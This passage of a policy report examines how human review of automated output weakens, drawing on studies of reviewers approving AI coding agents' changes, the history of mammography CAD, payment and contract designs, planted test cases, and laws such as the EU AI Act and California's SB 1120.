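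Duma and colleagues also report that 61% of 33,596 changes by agents in a broader set of popular projects had no recorded review. That figure overstates neglect, because people can read a change and merge it without commenting. Comment counts can also overstate how carefully people reviewed a change, because some comments are instructions to an agent, such as to fix an error. These made up about 26% of human comments on agents' changes, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. This may help explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five agents received more comments on average than people's changes, while Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' changes were more likely to receive none.

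### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. Approvals made up 30.1% of the first half of each person's reviews and 36.8% of the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

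The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code just as closely. But careful reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. All the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no decline in how specific, varied or constructive their comments were.

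These results are compatible with the fall in unreviewed changes, because a project can start requiring review of every change while each reviewer becomes quicker to approve. Neither study counted the defects that reviewers let through, so we cannot judge from them whether review got worse.

### Commercial pressure or learned trust

Some of the reduced checking looks like a reasonable response to experience. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Trust can also fall, as in a user study described in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), where people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

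The evidence for commercial pressure comes mostly from what developers say. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Reviewers had more work because there were more changes, the changes were larger, and some code authors did not take responsibility for what their AI had written. Reviewers who used AI to help did not find it easier to keep up. Developers thought it helped more when the company gave people time for review and code authors did more of the checking themselves.

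*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of these, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a bottleneck.

Vendors also have commercial reasons to reduce checking. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more changes, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first. A vendor that charges by use also earns more when agents run longer. But Anthropic first made auto mode the default on subscription plans, where customers pay mostly a fixed price, so usage fees probably don't fully explain the decision.

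None of these studies compared reviewers with and without output targets, or measured checking before and after staff cuts. Companies could begin by using their own records to test whether reviewers approve more changes and miss more defects just before a deadline.

### How far mammography is a guide

Permission prompts resemble screening mammograms in that nearly every case is harmless. Researchers can measure missed dangers much faster with prompts, because they can insert a dangerous command without putting anyone at risk.

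Code review is a poorer match for mammography because faults in AI-written code are still common. In one study cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), only 44% of the code agents produced remained in the versions developers saved. A reviewer who regularly finds problems has a reason to keep looking. According to the theory of reviewer effort, that reason will weaken if agents improve until faults are as rare as cancers in mammograms.

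Unlike radiologists, software teams can also test a change immediately, release it to a few users first and reverse it if something breaks. Reducing human review is therefore safer for code than for mammograms, at least for faults that tests can detect.

Tests are less useful for code that works but is hard to maintain, or that contains a security flaw nobody has thought to test for. Reviewers may also disagree about whether such code is faulty, whereas a biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has cancer. Review also serves other purposes, such as spreading knowledge of the program through the team, and counting missed defects would not show whether it still served them as well.

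Most missed cancers are discovered within a year or two, but no one may ever find out whether some AI decisions were right. If an agent exposes a password and a thief uses it months later, the victim may never trace the theft to the agent. If a manager approves an AI's recommendation to reject a job applicant, the company never learns how that person would have performed. Reviewers of such decisions could become careless without any rise in recorded errors.

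## Payment terms and contracts that reward careful review

If Medicare had paid for CAD for only a few years, and only at clinics that reported their results, it could probably have learned by about 2005 that CAD was not finding more invasive cancers. But terms like these mainly affect whether clinics buy software, not how carefully radiologists read. To reward careful reading, a clinic has to pay for the time it takes and count the cancers that radiologists miss. Cancer is too rare for a clinic to reliably measure how often one radiologist misses it, unless the clinic plants old mammograms with known cancers among the new ones.

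### Elmore and Lee's lessons from CAD

Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, drew four lessons from CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*

- Researchers need to find out when to show radiologists the software's output, because seeing it before forming their own view probably harms their judgement.
- Insurers should pay for AI only if patients do better, not because it scored well in a laboratory test.
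- The FDA should keep evaluating programs after it clears them, for example on newly collected images.
- Lawmakers should settle who is responsible when a cancer is missed.

On payment, they recommend "coverage with evidence development", in which an insurer pays while periodically reviewing evidence that clinics collect. They would want the evidence to show that more dangerous invasive cancers are detected and fewer interval cancers occur. This is a demanding standard, since even MASAI, the Swedish trial, did not prove that interval cancers fell.

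### Whether to pay separately for software

Other proposals differ on whether insurers should pay for AI at all. In *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, Parikh and Helmchen (2022) warn that a fee per use encourages overuse whenever the fee exceeds the benefit to the patient plus the value of the clinician's saved time. The danger is greater with software than with other devices because each additional use costs almost nothing. One alternative they suggest is to pay no separate fee, so that hospitals buy only software that saves or earns them money. Others are to pay for outcomes, offer prizes for solving particular problems, or pay more for software that works well across hospitals and patient groups.

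Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, worry more about underuse. Their team included employees of the drug company Bayer. They point out that a clinic pays for software that improves diagnosis, while most of the benefit goes to patients and insurers. They would therefore have insurers pay separately for better diagnosis, but usually not for faster reading, which already benefits the clinic. Insurers would sometimes pay without outcome data. They give breast cancer detection as an example, because proof of better survival takes years and finding cancers early is known to help.

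CAD would probably have met that condition in 2001. Freer and Ulissey had just reported finding 20% more cancers with CAD, and all the additional ones were at an early stage. Lobig and colleagues cite the spread of CAD as a reason for insurers to set clear criteria, but their own criteria might not have stopped that spread.

Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, favour a fee per patient, because only rich hospitals could afford a large price up front. Two of them had a financial interest in AI, which they disclosed. They suggest setting the fee at

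current fee for the human service × share of eligible patients who now receive it

If a specialist's eye examination costs $50 and 400 of 1,000 diabetic patients have one, the total is $20,000. Software priced at $20 per patient could examine all 1,000 for the same amount. The formula suits programs that replace the specialist, like the eye program that Abràmoff and colleagues use as their example. It doesn't help with mammography software that assists a radiologist, because the insurer still has to pay the radiologist.

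Useful software does sometimes struggle to gain users when there is no fee for using it. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Mori, East and colleagues, 2023) reports that in six randomised trials AI increased the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous polyps by 44%. Few clinics used it, probably in part because insurers did not pay for it. Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered opportunistic screening* describes a program that finds calcium in the heart's arteries on routine scans. The program raised prescriptions of preventive drugs by 44 percentage points in a randomised trial, yet its maker had trouble getting hospitals to adopt it.

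Mori and colleagues cite CAD as evidence that payment drives adoption. Payment probably does drive adoption, but CAD also shows that it can spread software that doesn't help. Underuse is a smaller risk in mammography, because the newer programs save radiologists' time and some clinics charge patients for them, so a sensible starting point there is to pay no separate fee, at least until a program has outcome data.

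### Evidence before payment

Medicare already requires outcome data for some hospital software. To earn an add-on payment for inpatients, a product must offer "substantial clinical improvement". Lobig and colleagues describe three requests for this payment from makers of radiology software. Medicare accepted a stroke program whose maker showed that patients recovered better after a hospital adopted it. It refused another stroke program because a program's agreement with experts about a scan does not prove that patients benefit.

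The third request was for Aidoc's program to find blood clots in the lungs. Deaths within 120 days fell from 15.5% to 9.6% after its introduction, but Medicare refused the request because the studies did not compare the program with other ways of putting urgent scans first. Companies can make their results look better by choosing a weak comparison, so an insurer needs to set the comparison in advance.

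Some products could avoid the test because a special FDA approval counted as proof of improvement. Medicare is ending that exception, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). Medicare's outpatient rules have been looser. Lobig and colleagues list five programs that received separate payment without having to show substantial clinical improvement. The evidence for one of them came mainly from 40 people and two 3D-printed models.

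In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed an interim policy of paying separately for medical software in outpatient care, under 36 billing codes (Auble, 2026, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). They would track the claims while developing a permanent payment method. Claims record how often hospitals use a program, but not whether it helps patients.

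### A temporary fee with a study attached

A temporary fee lets clinics use promising software while researchers test it. Parikh and Helmchen point to Medicare's add-on for new kidney drugs, which lasts two to three years before the cost becomes part of the ordinary payment. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* argues that such payments may not suit software that costs almost nothing to run, because they usually reflect costs rather than benefits. An insurer could avoid this problem by paying clinics to collect data for the research.

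The history of CAD shows that putting an end date on a payment is not enough. Congress's $15 payment for CAD expired after nine months, and Medicare replaced it with a slightly larger one without requiring evidence of results.

A study would have been feasible. Fenton and colleagues later estimated that a reliable answer needed 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. Medicare spent $19.5 million on screening CAD in 2003, enough for roughly a million mammograms at about $19 each. Most older women's mammograms that year were still read without CAD. A study with 375,000 mammograms in each group would have included more than 1,100 invasive cancers per group, and chance would have shifted the comparison by only about 8% either way. After a year of follow-up, Medicare could have had an answer by about 2005. The fees for the 375,000 mammograms read with CAD would have come to $7.2 million,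 compared with the $400 million a year that CAD eventually cost all insurers.

Companies could exploit a temporary fee by delaying the study and asking for extensions, so payment should stop automatically if the results are late. A program may also be out of date by the end of a five-year test, as Christoph Lee said in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*. MASAI took almost that long from its first participant to its results on interval cancers. Insurers could require vendors to test each update on stored mammograms, as Norwegian researchers did with two versions of Transpara.

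In a trial now under way, researchers led by UCLA will test Transpara on hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five US states, according to HealthExec's *Major screening AI trial* (2025). The researchers expect the results to inform insurance coverage, but no temporary fee depends on them.

### Paying for results or savings

Parikh and Helmchen describe contracts elsewhere in medicine that tie payment to results. One maker of heart implants has offered rebates of up to 45% if the device needs a revision. In Britain, health commissioners can hold back 2.5% of a hospital's payment until the hospital achieves agreed outcomes.

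In mammography, it matters which result a contract pays for. A bonus for each cancer found would have rewarded clinics for the extra DCIS that CAD detected and for recalling more women. Interval cancers are a better measure, but the contract would also need to limit recalls. A cancer registry should count the interval cancers so that a clinic can't gain by failing to look for them.

Even then, chance would decide most of a single practice's bonus. A practice that reads 12,500 mammograms a year would expect about ten interval cancers at the American rate of 0.8 per 1,000. Even if the quality of its reading stayed the same, the number would usually fall between four and 17. A vendor whose software examines a million mammograms would expect 800, and chance would change that by only about 7% either way. Payment for results therefore makes more sense for vendors and national programmes than for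 individual radiologists.

Parikh and Helmchen also suggest that vendors could share in the savings from their software. Some makers of antimicrobial catheters charge hospitals less in return for a share of the money saved by preventing infections, so they earn less when a catheter fails to prevent one.

Mammography software is different because its mistakes can be counted as savings. If it wrongly clears a woman, the programme immediately saves the cost of recalling her, and her cancer appears later. A vendor paid a share of the savings from avoided recalls or readings would profit from that mistake, much as WISeR's companies profit from a wrongful denial that nobody contests. Buyers could agree to share savings from avoided complications but not from care that patients do not receive.

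Such a ban would be easy to evade. An insurer could pay every vendor a flat fee but renew only the contracts of those that denied the most. The ban also wouldn't stop an insurer from gaining from its own denials, as Cigna did. If a buyer shares savings with a vendor, it could at least hold back the vendor's portion until researchers have followed the patients long enough to count the mistakes.

### Flat licences and hourly pay

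Clinics paid mostly fixed costs for CAD but received a fee for every use, so once they had covered those costs, nearly all of each further fee was surplus. Paying a flat annual licence instead of buying the system would have left this incentive unchanged.

A flat licence removes a clinic's financial incentive to use the software more only if the insurer also stops paying per use. The clinic then neither gains nor loses money by running the software on one more mammogram, except perhaps through faster reading, so it can decide on medical grounds. A licence price that rises with volume would in effect bring back the charge per use, and a single price for all clinics would be hard on small ones. A price based on a clinic's size and fixed for several years would reduce both problems.

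Neither kind of contract changes what a radiologist earns for spending longer on a difficult case. Hourly pay does, because the radiologist no longer loses fees by slowing down. For a practice that reads 12,500 mammograms a year, spending ten more seconds on each would add about 35 hours. At $250 an hour, that would cost about $8,700 a year, or 69 cents per mammogram, far less than Medicare ever paid for CAD.

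Hourly pay removes a reason to hurry, but it doesn't ensure careful review. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study earned an hourly wage, yet those with better AI still spent less time on each application. Employers can also restore the pressure with quotas, as Cigna's monthly scorecards for its salaried doctors suggest. A practice that adopts hourly pay should therefore limit how many cases each person reviews per day, as American regulators do for Pap smears. The size of any benefit is unknown.

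### Liability and access to records

A buyer could make the vendor pay when its software misses a cancer. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the American Medical Association's policy is that makers of autonomous AI, which decides without human review, should accept liability for its performance. That is reasonable because there is no radiologist to blame. Elmore and Lee warn that when software assists a radiologist, a missed cancer could lead to long lawsuits over who was responsible.

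Shifting liability to the vendor could also make the radiologist less careful. If the vendor paid half the penalty in the earlier example, a careful look would be worth about $0.23 to the radiologist instead of $0.45. The vendor could protect itself by having the software mark more spots, which would bring back early CAD's problem of false marks. It could also write instructions that make the radiologist responsible for everything the software leaves unmarked. Vendor liability therefore suits software that reads mammograms alone better than software that assists a radiologist.

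A contractual right to the software's records is cheaper and probably more useful. The contract could require the software to store its version, its marks and scores, and the radiologist's decisions before and after seeing them. It could also let the clinic link these records to later diagnoses. Lehman and colleagues had no record of the marks, so they could not check whether radiologists had overlooked unmarked cancers. The PRAIM researchers had such records and could compare the software's warnings with the diagnoses.

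The rate at which radiologists overrule the software is hard to interpret without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Radiologists rejected nearly all of early CAD's marks, and they were usually right to do so. If managers treat overrides as errors, radiologists will learn to agree with the software. Fear of lawsuits over stored records of their disagreements could have the same effect.

Someone also has to analyse the records. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) attributes the lack of evaluation in everyday practice to weak incentives, and recommends rigorous evaluation before and after hospitals start using a program. A contract could let the buyer withhold part of the price until the clinic and vendor produce the evaluation results.

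### Planted test cases

Airport security has a similar problem, because almost no bags contain a bomb. Software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, a method known as threat image projection. The screeners then learn whether they caught the weapon, and supervisors can follow each person's detection rate. Governments keep most of these rates secret.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested the idea in mammography for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in a test session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

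Lee told UW Medicine that radiologists in laboratory studies are more alert to cancer because they know the test contains many cancers. The same applies to the self-assessment sets described in *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, which also contain many cancers and give readers immediate feedback. These sets are useful for training, but a good score does not show that a radiologist reads as carefully in routine practice.

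Planted cases also help with small numbers. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees about ten cancers. If the radiologist's measured sensitivity is 85%, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / number of cancers)

| Cancers counted | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 real cancers in a year | ±22 percentage points |
| 50 planted cancers | ±10 points |
| 1,000 planted cancers (20 radiologists with 50 each) | ±2 points |

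The formula is only approximate for ten cancers, since its upper limit, 85% plus 22 points, is more than 100%. For a radiologist who found eight of ten, an exact calculation gives a range of 44% to 97%, which covers both a poor reader and an excellent one. With 50 planted cases, a clinic still couldn't tell a radiologist with 85% sensitivity from one with 80%, but it could usually identify one who had fallen to 60%.

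A clinic can also choose test cases with cancers that the software fails to mark. If the software marks 85% of cancers, a radiologist sees only one or two unmarked cancers a year. To measure automation bias directly, a clinic could plant 25 of these cases and compare the results with those of radiologists who read the same cases without software.

Having a radiologist read the 50 planted cases would cost little. At 2.8 minutes each, they would take 2.3 hours, which costs about $580 at $250 an hour, or 29 cents for each of the 2,000 real mammograms. Collecting suitable cases would cost more, and the system would have to remove each planted case before its report reached a patient's record.

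Radiologists may recognise the planted cases, which could lack earlier mammograms or come from an unfamiliar machine. They could then read those carefully and rush the rest. Planting healthy mammograms from the same archive would help, because an odd-looking case would no longer suggest cancer. It would also show whether a radiologist was passing the test by recalling more women. However, planting as many healthy cases as cancers would double the time spent reading planted cases.

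Fifty planted cancers a year would also make cancer about six times as common among the mammograms a radiologist reads, which could increase recalls of healthy women. Clinics could start with fewer planted cancers and pool the results across radiologists.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against paying for volume assumes that nobody can measure care. Planted cases would make care partly measurable, and a practice could use them to pay for accuracy. But with a margin of error of ten points, they are better suited to giving feedback and finding serious lapses than to ranking radiologists for bonuses.

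### The CAD fee under different terms

The table gives the likely effect of attaching each set of terms to CAD in 2001. These are estimates, because nobody tried any of them.

| Terms | Purchases of CAD | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|
| No fee without outcome data | Much slower | Little change |
| Temporary fee with a study | Fast at first, then slower from about 2005 | Little change |
| Payment for fewer interval cancers | Slower, because income would be uncertain | Slightly more reason for care |
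| Flat licence, with the fee per use kept | About the same | No change |
| Hourly pay for radiologists | About the same | Less reason to hurry |
| Ban on sharing savings | The same, because the fee did not depend on savings | No change |
| Vendor liability for missed cancers | Slower, because of a higher price | More false marks, perhaps less care |
| Right to outcome and override data | About the same at first | Missed cancers easier to trace |
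| Planted test cases | About the same | Serious lapses visible within a year or so |

Medicare would probably have avoided most of the spending if it had withheld the fee or paid it only as part of a study. The advantage of a study is that CAD might have turned out to work, and a study could have shown that. CAD's defenders could still have argued, as they did later, that results from film did not apply to digital mammograms, and Medicare might have had to pay for a second study.

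Storing marks and planting cases would have saved less money, at least at first. But it could have shown whether CAD made radiologists miss cancers, which the later comparisons left uncertain.

The temporary fee would have been the hardest term to keep to. Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for the original payment, and by 2005 many clinics that had bought machines and relied on the income would have sided with them. Automatic expiry would have helped, because manufacturers would then have had to persuade Congress to pass a new law after a study had found no benefit.

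## Laws and rules that require human review

Most laws on human review require a qualified person to take part or to follow a procedure, but very few require anyone to count the errors that person catches. An American clinic using CAD in 2005 could easily meet the mammography rules of the time. It would probably have met most of the newer rules on AI too, even though CAD was not helping radiologists find more invasive cancers.

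### What American mammography law checks

Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, and the FDA enforces it. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Quality standards*, a radiologist must have specialist certification or three months of formal training before reading mammograms alone, as well as 60 hours of mammography education and 240 supervised readings. After that, the radiologist must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. The rules do not limit how many mammograms a radiologist may read in a day, and they do not mention CAD.

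A radiologist who reads the minimum of 480 mammograms a year will find about two cancers. That is far too few for the radiologist to learn from or for a clinic to judge the radiologist's performance.

Each clinic must also audit its results every year. It follows up women with positive mammograms and calculates three figures, for the whole clinic and for each radiologist:

- the recall rate
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened
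- the share of women with positive mammograms who are diagnosed with cancer within a year

One radiologist reviews the figures and tells the others their results. There is no pass mark. The rules don't require the clinic to act on a poor result, but it must document any action it takes.

The rules were looser in 2005. The earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), required clinics to analyse their outcomes but did not name the three figures, which the FDA added in 2023. According to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), inspectors checked that each clinic had a system for recording the data.

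These audits could hardly have revealed CAD's shortcomings. Clinics must review earlier mammograms only when they happen to learn of a later cancer, so they cannot calculate their sensitivity. The rules also count DCIS and invasive cancer together, which would have made the extra DCIS found with CAD look like an improvement. Small changes would also be hidden by chance. A clinic that reads 12,500 mammograms a year and finds an average of 4.1 cancers per 1,000 would expect about 51 cancers a year, but the number would usually fall anywhere between 37 and 65.

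A rise in recalls as large as the one in Fenton's 2007 study would have been visible at a clinic of this size, since it would mean nearly 390 more women recalled a year. But the clinic could have attributed the rise to caution, and no rule required it to compare the years before and after it bought CAD.

Combined audits could have shown much more. Sixty clinics of this size together read 750,000 mammograms a year, the number that Fenton and colleagues thought necessary for a reliable answer. But clinics had to keep their audit records only until the next inspection, and did not have to send them to anyone who could combine them. Researchers eventually got their answer from regional registries.

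### How much evidence the FDA requires

The FDA evaluates software that assists radiologists mainly through tests in which radiologists read old cases with and without it. In January 2020 the agency moved mammography detection software into a lower risk class. A company no longer needs the full approval that R2 obtained in 1998. Instead, it can show that its program is as safe and effective as one already on sale and that it has met special requirements, such as testing whether the program helps radiologists as intended.

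The FDA learns much less after a program goes on sale. Manufacturers and hospitals must report serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a cancer that the software left unmarked looks like any other missed cancer. The agency can order further studies, but it does not routinely require makers of detection software to count interval cancers. A maker can also agree with the agency in advance on how it will update and test a program, so that it doesn't have to file a new application for each version.

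The FDA has required more direct evidence for software that works alone. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks eye photographs for disease caused by diabetes, without a specialist reading them. The maker tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, against minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity set in advance. Of the 198 patients with the eye disease whose images it could assess, the program identified 173, or 87%.

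The FDA's detection rule covers only software that a radiologist uses while reading, so no mammography program cleared under it may be the only reader. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would also have to be far larger in breast screening, because at five cancers per 1,000 women, finding 198 women with cancer would take nearly 40,000 participants.

A company can therefore sell its software on weaker evidence if a radiologist makes the final decision. That is reasonable only if the radiologist catches the software's mistakes, and the reading tests are a poor measure of that.

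### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most medical software that needs outside certification. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, under paragraph 3. The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

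Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Early CAD would have met nearly all of it:

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Early CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Mostly met, with a manual and training |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning might be enough |
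| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Met, since each symbol had a fixed meaning |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override it | Met, since radiologists rejected nearly all its marks |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop the system | Met, since they could turn it off |

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies only to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. No other part of the article specifies how many people must check a result.

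Unusually for legislation, 4(b) mentions automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it, which is weak protection. In the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians still followed wrong advice despite warnings.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because interval cancers can take two or three years to appear. Article 72 requires developers to monitor how their products perform after sale. It could benefit women more than Article 14 if regulators insisted on data about missed cancers.

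None of these duties yet applies to mammography software. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review counts medical devices in the second group, so as the law stands in December 2026, Article 14 will not affect European clinics' mammography software until August 2028.

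### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they are narrower for health data.

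An organisation can't avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, who signed off denials without opening the files, would have failed this test.

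European courts have applied the rule strictly. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers were automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. By that reasoning, a cancer score that radiologists almost always follow might count as an automated decision, although no court has ruled on such a case.

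This law would probably affect a programme like Spain's AITIC, in which software clears low-risk women without a human reading their mammograms, more than it would affect MASAI, in which a radiologist reads every mammogram. The law does not specify how long a reviewer should spend or how many errors they should catch, so a radiologist who looks at every image but misses half of the cancers that the software missed would still be meaningfully involved.

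### Clinicians and insurance denials

American states have written the most specific rules on human review of insurance claims. The best known is the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely only on data about groups of patients. The state may inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy.

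But California already required a clinician to make such denials. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in the lawsuit by Cigna members accuses the company of evading this duty. SB 1120 makes the duty harder to evade by specifying what the clinician must consider, and it covers reviews after treatment as well as before. It does not set a minimum review time or require anyone to measure how many denials are wrong.

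Other states soon followed. Nine had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, as Digital Health Insights reports, and Becker's' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists that year's additions. They vary in what they require:

- Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make each denial on medical grounds, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit the software at any time, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).
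- Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).
- Iowa lets AI make the first review but not serve as the sole basis for a denial. Utah requires insurers to publish how often they approve and deny requests.
- Washington's law, in force since June 2026, is closer to California's. Reviewers must evaluate each patient's history and circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

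A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision is the easiest of these rules to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's click makes the doctor's judgement part of the basis.

California has also begun to reduce review where it achieves little. Under SB 306, insurers must report their approval rates for certain services, and from 2028 they may not require advance approval for the ones they approve most often, according to the *2025 Year in Review* (2025) from the Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates most health coverage in the state. The case for leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread is similar, but an error there harms the woman instead of costing an insurer money.

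Many patients are not protected by state laws because most workers with insurance through their employer are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal benefits law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. KFF adds that the White House wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, while keeping general consumer protections. Federal rules do require a health professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage.

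### Enforcement so far

In October 2025 California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) announced that it had fined Cigna $500,000 for improperly reviewing claims and denying them as not medically necessary. The Becker's article *12 payers recently fined by states* explains that no physician had exercised clinical judgement. Cigna also agreed to re-review the affected claims, which may cost it more than the fine. The fine is about a fifth of the $2.4 million a year that Cigna had expected to save nationwide by adding one nerve test to its denial list.

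DMHC does not mention AI or SB 1120 in its account of the fine, so the fine seems to rest on the older duty. AI also does not appear in any headline in DMHC's list of announcements up to February 2026. This may be because SB 1120 is new and investigations often concern claims that are several years old.

The judge in the Cigna members' lawsuit addressed token review more clearly. He rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button", according to Hilton in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. But he dismissed some of the members' claims.

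Authorities can also use general consumer law. *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Texas is looking for evidence that UnitedHealth broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The investigation does not establish that the company broke the law, and denials can be improper whether or not software made them.

### Whether people can do what the rules assign them

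In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and to let the public review that evidence.

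The evidence from mammography supports part of Green's argument. Radiologists missed cancers that CAD had left unmarked, and the FDA treated the radiologist's final decision as a safeguard. But the argument is too sweeping if it means people add nothing. The arbitrators in the London study prevented thousands of unnecessary recalls, though they also overruled the software on some women who had cancer, so a programme needs to count both effects.

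In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona fits this description. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had recently gone from two people to one in each test car, and federal investigators also criticised its supervision of the drivers.

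Defenders of these rules reply that a named person who will have to answer for a decision is more careful than an anonymous one. California law applies this idea by requiring an insurer's written denial to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. The idea also has experimental support. For *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Those participants made fewer errors of automation bias than the others.

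The Uber driver was also accountable and still looked away, so accountability alone is not enough. What people are accountable for also matters. Cigna's doctors were accountable for how many cases they handled, which probably made them less careful.

Human review can also protect patients simply because it costs money. If regulators had enforced a real review of each claim at Cigna, many of the batch denials would have cost the company more than they saved. But the same cost would also discourage insurers from denying claims they are right to refuse.

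### Four kinds of requirement

The table sorts the rules by what they require, and estimates whether a clinic using CAD in 2005 would have had to change anything.

| Requirement | Examples | Would a CAD clinic in 2005 have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person present | Illinois's and Iowa's laws on denials, the FDA's rule that detection software does not replace a radiologist | Yes |
| A process followed | SB 1120, most of Article 14, the GDPR guidelines, mammography audits, instructions to read before seeing the marks | Mostly, though nobody checked the order of reading |
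| A workload limit | The daily maximum for Pap smear slides | Probably, unless the limit was very low |
| A measured rate of errors caught | Rechecks of negative Pap smears, in part | No, because it did not record which cancers CAD had left unmarked |

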